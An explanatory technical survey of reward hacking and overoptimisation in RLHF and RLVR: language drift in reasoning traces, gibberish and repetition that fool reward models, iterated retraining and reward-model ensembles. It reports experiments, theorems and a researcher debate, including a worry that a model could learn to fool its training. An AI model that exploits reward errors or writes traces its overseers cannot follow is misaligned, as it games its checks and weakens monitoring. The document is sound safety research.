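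If length penalties had led the model to invent a more compact code, the code should have been shorter. The post argues that the model was imitating people's hurried notes. It also cites a Chinese phrase in a reasoning trace that has a wrong character pronounced the same as the right one, a mistake people make when they type phonetically.

### Sullivan and Koller's theorems

Sullivan and Koller define language drift by comparing a model with P, an idealised distribution of what people would write in response to a prompt. P covers the reasoning trace and the final answer together. The drift of a policy π is

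LD(π) = average over prompts of Σ P(y) ln( P(y) / π(y) ).

This is a KL divergence with the human distribution P first, so it averages over what people would write rather than what the model writes. A model drifts under this measure when it stops producing things people would say. Nobody can calculate P, but the proofs only require that it exist.

Drift in this sense can be large even when every word is ordinary. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time and wrongly 10% of the time, always wording each answer the same way. The drift is about 0.37 nats for a model that answers correctly 99.9% of the time, about 1.06 nats for one that gives the wrong answer once in a million replies, and infinite for one that never gives it.

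The paper's first theorem is that RLVR allows unlimited drift. The paper defines an RLVR run as any sequence of models whose average reward never falls, where a correct final answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The proof mixes the starting model with a policy that always writes the reasoning trace people would be least likely to write, followed by the best answer. As the second policy's share grows, reward rises and drift increases without limit. The reward doesn't penalize this drift because the checker ignores the trace.

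The proof concerns what the reward permits, not what training is likely to do. It assumes a model that can reach the right answer after any trace, whereas real models often need their reasoning to do so. It also ignores how unlikely a policy is to sample the required trace. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that RLVR need not cause drift, and cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

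In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, drift has a finite limit if each model in the sequence fits the training examples at least as well as the one before. The examples include the traces as well as the answers, so a model can't abandon the language of the traces without fitting the examples worse. The limit depends on how far the examples are from human language and could be very large. Both results also assume that text has a maximum length and that P, the training data and the models give every possible text some probability, however small.

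A KL penalty would also limit drift, at least for the best policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, that policy never gives a reply less than exp(−1/λ) times its reference probability, so its drift can exceed the starting model's by at most 1/λ nats. The limit is 20 nats when λ is 0.05 and 1,000 when λ is 0.001. This follows from the formula for the best policy and isn't part of Sullivan and Koller's argument.

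Their final theorem shows that raising any cap on drift raises the maximum reward a policy can reach. This is because the policy with the highest reward gives only the most common correct answer, so its drift is infinite. Moving any other policy part of the way towards it raises both reward and drift.

Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't limit drift without limiting performance, and suggest that this may explain R1-Zero's losses. But as they acknowledge, the theorem doesn't determine how much a limit would reduce reward, and the reduction could be negligible. In the example above, drift grew only because the model stopped making mistakes, a change no reader would mind. They reply that if a model solves hard problems while reasoning as people do when they get them wrong, its words must have changed meaning. That argument applies to problems people usually get wrong, but better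 reasoning in ordinary English would also lead to better answers.

The theorems concern new but internally coherent language and exclude text that exploits a learned reward model, such as the repeated tokens that a sentiment classifier can reward. They therefore don't cover the failure that the KL penalty prevented in Ziegler's experiment.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Sullivan and Koller suspected that drift arises when a model has to learn something new and hardly occurs when training only strengthens an existing skill. They tested this on GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems, with pretrained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained each model five times with a variant of GRPO and five with supervised fine-tuning.

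Before RLVR, the models answered the question and then went on to invent and answer more, and the test counted only the last answer. Qwen's last answer was right 20% of the time, and in another 41% of cases its first answer was right, so much of what it had to learn was to stop. RLVR raised its accuracy to 79%. Llama and Gemma had little skill to begin with. Llama's first or last answer was right 8% of the time and Gemma's 3%, and RLVR raised these rates to 23% and 12%.

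Sullivan and Koller measured how easy the traces were to follow by showing three small chat models the first part of each trace, from 0% to 90% of it, without the question. The chat models then guessed the answer that the trained model went on to give. The table summarises the guesses in one number per comparison, and a negative number means that the RLVR traces were harder to follow than those from supervised fine-tuning.

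| Model | Task | Accuracy after RLVR | Best versions compared | Versions matched for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Mostly new | 23% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Mostly new | 12% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mostly familiar | 79% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The researchers also replaced the chat models with copies of the same model from the other training runs. For both Llama and Gemma, the RLVR copies understood each other less well than the fine-tuned copies did, which suggests that each run had drifted in its own direction. If so, a developer couldn't count on a copy from one run to monitor the reasoning of a copy from another.

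The results fit the hypothesis but are weak evidence for it. The task was familiar to only one model, Qwen, so the difference could be due to something else about Qwen. Llama and Gemma were also wrong most of the time after RLVR, and muddled working is hard to follow in any language, whereas the fine-tuned models had learned to copy one clear style of solution. Sullivan and Koller's printed example from Llama is in ordinary English but confuses the price of a dog with the price of grooming it. They acknowledge that their models never became as illegible as some leading ones, and that they haven't yet tested the theorem about the downside of limiting drift.

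### Why answers stay readable when traces don't

One explanation for the contrast between the answer and the trace is that only the answer is read. The answer must be in a form the checker can recognise, such as a number in the right place or code that runs. Developers also train answers with reward models, and people read the answers before release. If this is right, RLVR without reward models or human readers should also damage the prose around an answer.

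*Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* provides some support from GRPO experiments on models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters that had learned to reason from R1's output. The researchers sampled replies at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and added a bonus for varied output. In several runs, accuracy held steady or rose while odd tokens such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" spread through the text. The high temperature degraded the final answers as well as the reasoning traces, so the prose got worse even next to a checked answer.

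The history of supervised traces is less clear. Claude's traces are usually easy to read, and one commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* attributes this to training that rewarded readable traces, directly or by accident. Another commenter thinks a good starting point may be enough, because Gemini, Grok, Kimi and others also write fairly ordinary traces. But the public doesn't know how most of those models' developers treated the traces, so these examples can't show which explanation is right.

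Supervision can damage a model's traces, as it did with OpenAI's o3. According to a commenter who had studied them, o3's traces had unusual wording before safety training but rarely repeated phrases like "disclaim disclaim". Such repetition became more common after safety training, which included supervised fine-tuning on the traces. Presumably, supervision does this kind of damage when the examples or the training method are poor.

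Another explanation is that drift is useful, and strange traces survive because they lead to better answers. R1-Zero's losses under the language penalty and Jose's deletion test both fit this, but both have other explanations. The evidence against it is more direct. In the high-temperature runs, coherent reasoning appeared between the odd tokens, which the models seemed to ignore. In nostalgebraist's comparison, 71% of Targon's most illegible replies were wrong. V3.2's abbreviations didn't save tokens.

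None of this rules out useful drift in larger models. A commenter on the GRPO experiments predicted that a longer run would teach a model to make some use of the junk simply because it was there. The researchers also rewarded short replies to encourage compressed but useful reasoning, but with small token budgets the models mostly stopped reasoning and guessed.

The evidence best fits a mixture of causes. Some strange text is human shorthand, some comes from a fault in how a company runs the model, and some is drift that the reward does not penalize. To test the first explanation directly, researchers could train one model with a checker alone and another with a checker plus a reward model that scores the prose, then compare how their answers read.

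### What carries over to RLHF

Long RLVR runs without a KL penalty weaken Korbak and colleagues' claim that the penalty accounts for the success of RLHF. Starting from a fluent model seems to be enough to prevent degenerate text when the reward doesn't favor it.

A learned reward model evaluates the whole reply, so it usually gives broken prose a low score, whereas an answer checker tests only the answer. That should make RLHF safer than RLVR against ordinary drift. But a reward model also has errors that training can exploit. Lambert says that verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimisation, which is why the penalty now plays a smaller role.

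The GRPO experiments on small models included a rough imitation of a reward that favours gibberish. The researchers made the KL coefficient λ negative, so the models earned a bonus for moving away from the reference policy as well as a reward for correct answers. The models often solved the problem in clear English and then added hundreds of repeated punctuation marks or random tokens, which they couldn't explain when asked. The checker didn't penalise the added text, and the bonus rewarded it.

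At a low sampling temperature of 0.3, models trained with λ = −0.05 often stayed fully legible after two passes through the training problems. The negative penalty still rewarded gibberish, but the policy rarely sampled text that would earn this bonus. A reward model's errors should be harder to find than the bonus, which grows slightly with each improbable token. But if a reward model scores partly broken text above good answers, results with the negative penalty may be a better guide than the lack of degeneration in models trained against a checker.

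## Retraining the reward model on fresh samples

The KL penalty and short training runs keep the policy away from the reward model's errors without correcting them. In iterated RLHF, developers try to remove the errors. They have people rate the latest policy's outputs, retrain the reward model on those ratings, and then train the policy again.

### One round, step by step

Suppose a reward model overrates long replies with a patch of nonsense in the middle, as NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model did. The policy occasionally writes such a reply, gets a high reward, and starts to write more of them. At the end of the round, developers sample pairs of replies from this policy and send them to raters, who nearly always prefer the reply without the nonsense. The developers add these comparisons to the training data and train a new reward model. If the new model scores nonsense below clean text,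 the next run of reinforcement learning trains the policy to stop writing nonsense.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, give a formula for how strongly one comparison corrects the reward model. Let m be the reward model's margin, its score for reply A minus its score for reply B. One small training step on that pair changes m by about

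−η (P_model − P_people) ‖∇m‖².

Here η is the learning rate, P_model is the reward model's estimate of how often people prefer A, P_people is how often they really do, and ‖∇m‖² measures how strongly the margin responds to changes in the network. If A is gibberish and the reward model predicts that people will prefer it 99% of the time, but nobody does, the bracket is 0.99 and the margin shrinks.

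The bracket can never exceed 1, so very large errors don't get proportionately large corrections. Other things being equal, a gibberish reply that leads by 16 points, as TOMPA's did, at first loses its lead about as fast as one that leads by 5, so it takes more training to correct. The formula also covers only the pair that people rated. Other kinds of nonsense lose their high scores only if the network represents them similarly to the rated gibberish.

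Raters can correct only what they see. In a batch of 1,000 pairs, or 2,000 replies, junk that makes up 1% of the policy's output would appear about 20 times, which is probably enough to matter. Junk that appears once in 9,200 replies, the rate Lyu and colleagues found before training, would have only about a 20% chance of appearing in the batch. So retraining does little about rare junk until reinforcement learning has made it common.

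For the same reason, retraining can't explain why the first round of RLHF usually produces readable text. Hollinsworth and colleagues used one reward model per run, with no second round, and the output was still mostly fluent.

### Retraining without new ratings

Some of the benefit of retraining may not require new ratings. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats overoptimisation as a mismatch between the replies the reward model was trained on and those it now scores. A reward model has limited capacity, so it fits best the kinds of reply that the fine-tuned model writes often. The paper shows that standard RLHF may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited training data.

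The remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, reweighted to match the current policy. If the current policy is ten times as likely as the fine-tuned model to write a pair of replies, that pair counts ten times as much. In the paper's illustration, the correction comes after 200,000 samples, and training can then continue to a better policy. Standard PPO stagnates, while the corrected method reaches a higher final reward with no additional data.

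Reweighting the old comparisons should help less against gibberish, because if they contain none, no reweighting can teach the reward model to score it low. Raters see a new kind of degenerate text only when fresh samples include it.

### From continuous labelling to batches

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues tried collecting all the ratings before reinforcement learning began. They also tried an online version, in which labellers kept rating fresh samples while the policy trained and the team retrained the reward model at intervals. Online collection gave the best summaries, but it tied labelling, reward modelling and reinforcement learning into one complicated system and made label quality harder to control. The team recommended collecting data in batches instead. Stiennon and colleagues did this in 2020, alternating between collecting large batches of comparisons and retraining the reward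 model on everything collected so far.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic updated both the reward model and the policy about once a week. Their reward models had been unreliable at high scores, which they attributed to a shortage of comparisons between very good replies. They collected more of these by having crowdworkers compare replies from the best current policy. They trained each new policy from the same initial model, not from the previous week's policy. Among policies trained on equal amounts of data, crowdworkers preferred the one whose data included online samples, so the gain didn't come only from having more data.

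Meta trained Llama 2's chat models in five rounds, according to *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). Before each round, the team collected comparisons of the latest model's replies, because a reward model quickly becomes unreliable on kinds of reply it wasn't trained on. The first four rounds used rejection sampling, in which the model writes several replies to a prompt and then trains on the one with the highest score. The fifth round added PPO.

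Gauthier and colleagues write that leading developers have shifted to iterated RLHF, and Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write that industry has widely adopted it. But the developers' papers they cite for this date from 2019 to 2023, so these papers don't establish how companies trained the models they released in 2025 and 2026. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists retraining as a recognised defence against overoptimisation, alongside methods that penalise uncertain rewards, but it describes research, not any company's training method.

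### What the gold-reward curve predicts

Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to estimate what several rounds could achieve. In a single round, gold reward is d (α − β ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They made two assumptions:

- The constants α and β stay the same in every round.
- The distances d add up, so k equal rounds that cover a total distance d each cover d/k.

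Each round then earns (d/k) (α − β ln(d/k)). Multiplying by k gives the total:

R(d) = d (α − β ln d + β ln k).

At a given total distance, k rounds therefore earn β d ln k more gold reward than one. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = k exp(α/β − 1), which is k times the single-round distance. Gold reward at the peak is still β times the distance, so it also grows k-fold. KL divergence is d², so its value at the peak grows by a factor of k².

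The table uses the same illustrative values as before, α = 1 and β = 0.5. In the last column, total divergence is fixed at 7.4 nats, the best stopping point for a single round.

| Rounds | KL divergence at the peak (nats) | Gold reward at the peak | Gold reward at 7.4 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 30 | 2.72 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 67 | 4.08 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 118 | 5.44 | 3.24 |

Each round of retraining adds as much as the first if the policy can move further every time, but less than the one before if the total distance it can move is fixed.

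The formula can't hold for every number of rounds k, because it implies that gold reward at a fixed distance grows without limit as k increases. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail beyond some number of rounds, because the curve breaks down for very short distances, but they don't know where that happens.

Both assumptions are doubtful. A reward model retrained on ten times as much data should have better constants than the first, but a policy that has already made the easy improvements may gain less from the next round. The distances add up only if each round pushes the policy in the same direction. If two rounds push in unrelated directions, their KL divergences add instead, and the policy ends up closer to its starting point than the formula implies.

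The prediction also depends on ending each round near its peak. With the same constants, a round that travels three times the best distance ends with a gold reward of −0.40. Four such rounds would total −1.6, so retraining would compound the damage.

Gao and colleagues point out that the number of rounds, k, affects only the β term, so more rounds don't reduce the α term, which includes the loss from random noise in the proxy's scores. Any optimiser will mistake some of that noise for quality. The formula also doesn't cover mistakes by the raters. If labellers reward copying, as Ziegler's did, a reward model retrained on their fresh ratings will reward copying too.

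### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Developers can also improve the constants directly by using a larger proxy. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that a single value of α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. In the example above, cutting β from 0.5 to 0.4 would raise the peak gold reward by about a third, from 1.36 to 1.79, and move the peak from 7.4 nats to about 20. The formula predicts a larger gain from a second round.

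Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of data. Beyond a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons, all the reward models improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models didn't pass the threshold much sooner than small ones, although the researchers note that some of OpenAI's other internal results contradicted this.

To check whether the small datasets had given the network too little training, they trained it on the same comparisons four times instead of once. Gold reward didn't change. One pass over four times as many comparisons did substantially better, so the reward model needed more information about people's preferences, not more training. They also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data.

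In iterated RLHF, each new round usually provides more data as well as fresher data, so it's hard to separate their effects in an experiment that retrains on all the accumulated comparisons.

### Four rounds in a controlled experiment

Wolf and colleagues ran the most direct test of repeated rounds. They started with a fine-tuned Pythia policy of 410 million parameters and took instructions from AlpacaFarm, a dataset built for simulating RLHF. A gold reward model of 7 billion parameters replaced the human raters. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of replies to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labeled the preferred reply in each pair, and the researchers trained a new proxy reward model on those labels. The proxy had 70 million parameters in most runs and 160 million in others. They then trained the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds, using eight random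 seeds for most configurations.

They set λ at 0.0001. On the scale of the earlier calculation, a penalty that weak would stop the policy only at 25 million nats, so it probably had almost no effect. The experiment is therefore close to a test of retraining without a KL penalty.

With the first reward model, gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats of KL divergence and became negative. By the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the fine-tuned model kept positive gold scores even at high divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed each round, but the gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four, whichever design the researchers used.

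The designs differed in what they carried over from earlier rounds.

| Carried over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Latest round only; an equal-sized sample from all rounds; all rounds pooled | Pooling worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats, and all three beat a single round |
| Reward models | Latest only; mean score of all; lowest score of any; one model with averaged weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters; at 160 million, the mean and lowest scores came close to pooling the data |
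| Starting policy | The fine-tuned model; a blend of the previous round's first and last policies; the latest policy | Restarting from the fine-tuned model was the most robust |

By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had comparisons from four batches of 1,000 instructions, while the others had comparisons from only one. Gao and colleagues would predict a better reward model from the extra data alone, as Wolf and colleagues acknowledge. A single batch is also less data than Gao's reward models needed to become useful. That threshold may not apply to different models and data, but if it does, the first-round reward model was unusually poor and its collapse unusually severe.

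The runs that used only the latest comparisons are better evidence that fresh samples help. Each round trained the reward model on the same amount of data and restarted the policy from the same point, yet the fourth-round policy did not collapse as the first-round policy had. The difference was which policy's replies the gold model had labeled. Unfortunately, this is the only configuration that the researchers ran with just four seeds.

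The combined reward models are unusual ensembles because each member learned from a different policy's output. Averaging the scores of 70-million-parameter models brought no significant gain over using the newest one alone. Ensembles whose members all learn from the same comparisons are a separate case.

The starting policy mattered a great deal. When each round continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold reward at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's replies became less and less varied. Such a policy rarely samples better replies, so even a good reward model has little to reinforce. Raters also receive pairs of near-identical replies, which can teach the reward model very little. Blending policies improved the average but didn't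 restore the seeds that had overoptimised badly.

These runs had far more room for gibberish than ordinary ones. At 200 nats, a policy could write the 200-token gibberish string from the earlier example in about 10% of its replies, and it could write the token loop every time. Wolf and colleagues tracked scores but not readability, so their results don't show whether the first-round policies collapsed into broken text or into poor but fluent answers. Still, they show that retraining protects a policy at distances where the KL limit on junk is weak.

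Repeated rounds of retraining are not guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if developers could train a policy against it, retrain on that policy's output, and get the same reward model back. Earlier work on feedback loops proves that repeated retraining reaches a stable model under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in what the policy writes. Reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, because a slight change in the scores can make a very different reply the best one.

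### Can retraining reinforce an error?

Gauthier and colleagues argue that retraining can make matters worse, through what they call alignment collapse. Ordinary iterated RLHF optimizes the policy for its current reward, without accounting for how its replies will change the next reward model. In their account, the policy exploits the reward model's errors, and retraining on the resulting replies reinforces them.

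They derive what a policy would maximise if it took the next round into account. It is the ordinary reward plus a correction for each reply's effect on the retrained reward model. In a simplified version, where raters give each reply a numerical score U and the reward model gives it r, the correction is

−(r − U) ‖∇r‖².

This lowers the reward for any reply the reward model overrates. Their method adds an approximation of the correction to the training objective.

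The formula also gives the direction in which one step of retraining moves the score, so retraining on an overrated reply lowers that reply's score. This seems at first to count against their argument. For an error to grow, something else has to go wrong, and their experiments suggest that the reward model's size is the problem. A network too small to represent people's preferences may correct one mistake by creating another.

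In the first experiment, the policy was a point in a ten-dimensional space, and true quality peaked at one location. The reward model was a small network, retrained each time on the latest 50 samples, five of them new. Ordinary training moved towards the peak and then drifted away, while the corrected version reached it. Collapse was most likely when the network was too small to represent the true quality, and a larger network substantially improved ordinary training.

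They also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 500 iterations. In each iteration, the policy wrote eight replies to a prompt and was trained on the highest-scoring one. They trained only the last layer of the reward model, which limited what it could learn. A Qwen model compared the trained policies on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The corrected policy won 440 comparisons to 256, with 121 ties. This version needed the simulated raters' true preferences to calculate the correction. A practical version that estimated the correction from successive reward models won 242 to 201, with 374 ties.

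These results show that the correction helps, but they cannot show that retraining does harm, because the experiments compared two kinds of iterated training and included no policy trained against a fixed reward model. The researchers also did not report that the uncorrected language model wrote gibberish. In practice, fresh ratings are useful only if the reward model is large enough to learn from them, which fits the gains Wolf and colleagues saw from larger reward models.

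### Does the reward model need to be robust?

In 2023, the AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt (Redwood Research) and Adam Gleave (FAR.AI) debated how much protection fresh ratings provide. They did so in the comments on two posts, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) and *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023).

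Greenblatt argued that RLHF only needs a reward model that captures people's preferences about the replies the current policy writes, not one that resists every attack. Each batch of ratings allows a bit more optimisation before the reward model fails, and developers then collect the next batch. A fragile reward model therefore increases the number of ratings needed but doesn't break the method. He added that this number seemed manageable and was falling as models grew, and that the KL penalty was presumably important too.

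Gleave accepted much of this. He thought the process would probably work with enough human data and some tuning. At worst, the policy would bounce from one exploit to another, which would be useless but probably not dangerous. But he thought RLHF could need a great many ratings. The number might grow in proportion to the task's difficulty if the reward model generalises well from each correction, or exponentially if people have to mark down nearly every exploit individually. He also expected developers to need far more training steps once they wanted models to learn new skills, not just bring out skills from pretraining. Ratings might then be too slow or too few to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model.

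Wolf and colleagues' results support Greenblatt's central claim, at least on a small scale. Reward models trained only on the latest policy's replies prevented the collapse, but pooling replies across rounds worked even better. A policy that restarts from the fine-tuned model again produces replies like those from earlier rounds before it reaches new ones, so the reward model has to score both kinds accurately.

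Gleave's worry about timing is realistic. Tiwari and colleagues saw a policy reach a perfect score with an empty opening sentence within 100 steps, and a weekly labelling cycle can't interrupt a run that short. If developers discard the exploiting policy before the next round, they lose one training run and gain examples of the exploit, but if they continue from it, they may not recover. Gleave suggested rolling the policy back to an earlier checkpoint after each batch of ratings and repeating the training with the new reward model. He expected this to be safer but to need many more ratings. Restarting from the fine-tuned model, as Anthropic did, is a more drastic rollback.

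He also argued that adversarial training, in which developers train a system on attacks that have beaten it, had improved other systems but left them vulnerable. He saw no reason why RLHF, which does this only incidentally, would do better. His evidence came partly from the board game Go, where his team trained an adversary against KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* reports that the adversary won 96% of games against a superhuman version and 72% against a much stronger one. It won by luring KataGo into building a circular group of stones that the program wrongly evaluated as safe.

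KataGo's lead developer and Gleave's team both tried to fix the flaw. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, the paper on the attack, found that the core weakness persisted in versions trained to resist it. A year later, *Beyond the Board* (2024) reported that two kinds of adversarial training stopped the original attack. New attacks still beat every defence the researchers tested, but finding them took more computing power than attacking an undefended KataGo.

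Go is an imperfect comparison because the adversary could make any legal move and was trained only to beat a fixed opponent. A policy in RLHF starts out fluent, trains for a limited time, and is usually penalized for moving away from ordinary text. If every repair makes the next exploit harder to find, an ordinary policy may never find it. The nearest test on language models is Adv-RM, where two rounds of retraining stopped a purpose-built attacker. That result supports Greenblatt's view, although the researchers tested only one kind of attacker.

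Greenblatt also suggested that DPO, which had just appeared, might solve the problem because it has no separate reward model to exploit. Gleave guessed that the problem would remain but become implicit, and proposed testing DPO the way Gao and colleagues had tested ordinary RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues later did so and found that DPO overoptimises too.

In the first exchange, Gleave's central concern was lasting damage to the model, not the number of ratings. He argued that if training ever rewards bad behaviour, it may strengthen a part of the model that works against people's interests, and later corrections might teach that part to fool the training process instead of removing it. By the second exchange, he no longer treated this as central. He also raised tasks too complex for people to judge, where fresh ratings provide no useful correction. Fresh ratings can correct gibberish, because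 any rater can mark it down.

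## Reward-model ensembles

A reward-model ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, trained on the same comparisons, into one reward. Fresh ratings correct a reward model's errors only after the policy has started to exploit them, whereas an ensemble may keep some errors from earning reward, and it needs no new ratings. The practice is as old as modern RLHF. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) point out in *WARM* that the 2017 work on simulated locomotion and Atari games already averaged the scores of several reward models.

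### Combining the scores

Reward models trained on the same comparisons still differ by chance, because each starts with a new, randomly initialized scoring layer and processes the comparisons in a different order. They give similar scores to replies like those in the data, but their scores can differ widely on more unusual text, so a string that one model overrates by accident may get low scores from the rest.

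Developers can combine the scores in several ways:

- The mean is the average of all the scores.
- The minimum is the lowest score that any member gives.
- The variance penalty subtracts u times the variance from the mean. The variance is the average squared distance between the members' scores and their mean, and u sets how heavily disagreement counts.

The table shows invented scores from three reward models, with u at 0.5.

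| Reply | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean with variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 1 | 9 | 3 | −1 | −6.33 |
| Padded answer | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 7.67 |

The mean still ranks the gibberish above the ordinary answer, because model 3's error is big enough to outweigh the other two scores. The minimum and the variance penalty both rank it below the ordinary answer. None of the methods in the table stops the padded answer, because all three models overrate it.

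Averaging helps more when the ensemble is larger. TOMPA's gibberish scored +33.64 on one reward model. If it scored about −3.42, the score for random tokens, on four others, the mean of the five would be about +4, well below the score for GPT-5's answers.

Training on comparisons determines only the differences between a reward model's scores, so all of one model's scores for a prompt may sit 5 points above the others'. If the ensemble uses the minimum score, that model would almost never supply it and so would have little effect. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) fixes this by adding a small term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. An offset doesn't change how the mean ranks replies to a prompt, because it raises all their scores equally.

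### Five reward models against one

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) adapted Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of replies to 46,000 prompts. The researchers trained five proxy reward models, usually with 44 million parameters each, on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels, because human raters disagree about a quarter of the time. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters.

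"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" first tested ensembles with best-of-n sampling, choosing among as many as 12,500 replies to each prompt. Overoptimisation did not appear when replies were scored by the ensemble's minimum reward, or by its mean reward minus a variance penalty. It did appear with the mean alone when the labels were noisy. Compared with the average single reward model, the ensembles improved the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

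Overoptimisation was harder to control with reinforcement learning. Over 3,000 steps of PPO without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with λ = 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a λ of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

To outweigh the KL penalty, the token loop from the earlier example would need a reward advantage of about 24 points at λ = 0.2 but only 1.2 points at λ = 0.01. In the runs with the weaker penalty, most of the protection against loops therefore had to come from the reward.

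The sample replies in Coste and colleagues' appendix fit this. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained against a single reward model with a small KL penalty named the right airport, then repeated that it is "a major hub for a variety of airlines" and "a popular destination for travelers". Its analogy for cloud computing became a series of sentences beginning "It is the cloud that is". Many readers would call this degenerate text. The policies trained against ensembles answered the airport question without looping, although they disagreed about how far away the airport was. The one trained with the variance penalty repeated itself in its answer about cloud computing. The samples cover only two prompts, and the study otherwise measured scores rather than readability, so they are only weak evidence that ensembles reduce loops.

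When the policy maximised the mean score of the five models trained on noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew by a factor of about 2.5 during training. This suggests that the policy was moving towards text that only some of the models overrated. With the variance penalty, the variance grew by about 20%.

Coste and colleagues extended some runs to 10,000 steps, with λ at 0.01 and noisy labels, and the ensembles' gold reward stayed close to its best. So an ensemble, unlike keeping runs short, can still protect a policy when training runs longer. Ensembles of four and five members did about equally well, and both did noticeably better than ensembles of three.

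An ensemble also protects against an unlucky seed. In best-of-n sampling, the proxy reward model with the highest error on held-out comparisons was not overoptimised, while some with lower errors were. A developer who trained only one reward model couldn't have told from its held-out error whether it would be overoptimised.

### Errors that every member shares

The five proxies all started from the same pretrained language model, which may have limited how much they could differ. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving had earlier got negative results with reward ensembles and suspected that a shared starting model was the reason.

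To test reward-model ensembles, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in their random seeds, which also changed the text they learned from. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times per task, producing 25 reward models for each size and task. A fine-tune ensemble combined five reward models built on the same pretrained model, and a pretrain ensemble combined five built on different ones. People provided the preference labels, and a larger T5 reward model scored the results.

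The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation below one percentage point at every size on the dialogue and summarisation tasks. Their top choices often differed when they scored many new replies. Given 16 summaries of the same post, two 3-billion-parameter reward models gave the highest score to the same summary 57% of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 40% of the time if they didn't.

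Ensembles worked better when their members varied more. When reward models were used to pick the best of 64 summaries, the chosen summary beat one from the fine-tuned model 85.3% of the time with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model, 87.3% with a fine-tune ensemble and 90.0% with a pretrain ensemble. The table shows the larger model's average scores for policies that Eisenstein and colleagues trained with PPO on the dialogue task. They used the smallest reward models and averaged the members' scores.

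| λ | Single reward model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong KL penalty, the ensemble hardly mattered. As the penalty weakened, the single reward model failed first and the pretrain ensemble held up best, but even its policies were worse with a penalty of 0.025 than with 0.05. Larger reward models gave better protection, and with 3 billion parameters, even a single reward model produced better policies at 0.025 than at 0.1.

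Eisenstein and colleagues found less benefit from ensembles than Coste's team had, and they ranked the methods differently. Averaging the ensemble's rewards was usually the best method or close to it, and taking the minimum was generally the worst. This may be partly because Coste's team added random label errors, which ensembles are good at cancelling.

They then looked at how the trained policies wrote, and found exploits that got past the pretrain ensemble:

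- On the dialogue task, about half the replies became lists, compared with about 8% of the replies in the training data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the longest passage copied from the post doubled too.
- Policies rewarded for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries that left out numbers.

All of these are fluent, and every member of the ensemble rewarded them. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

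Reward models in an ensemble can share a bias toward length. Suppose raters slightly prefer longer summaries, and three reward models learn to add 0.009, 0.010 and 0.011 points per word. A 100-word summary then gets a length bonus of 0.9 to 1.1 points, and a 300-word one gets 2.7 to 3.3, so even the lowest of the three bonuses triples. With u at 0.5, the variance-penalized score would keep rising until the summary reached 15,000 words, because the models disagree only about the size of the bonus.

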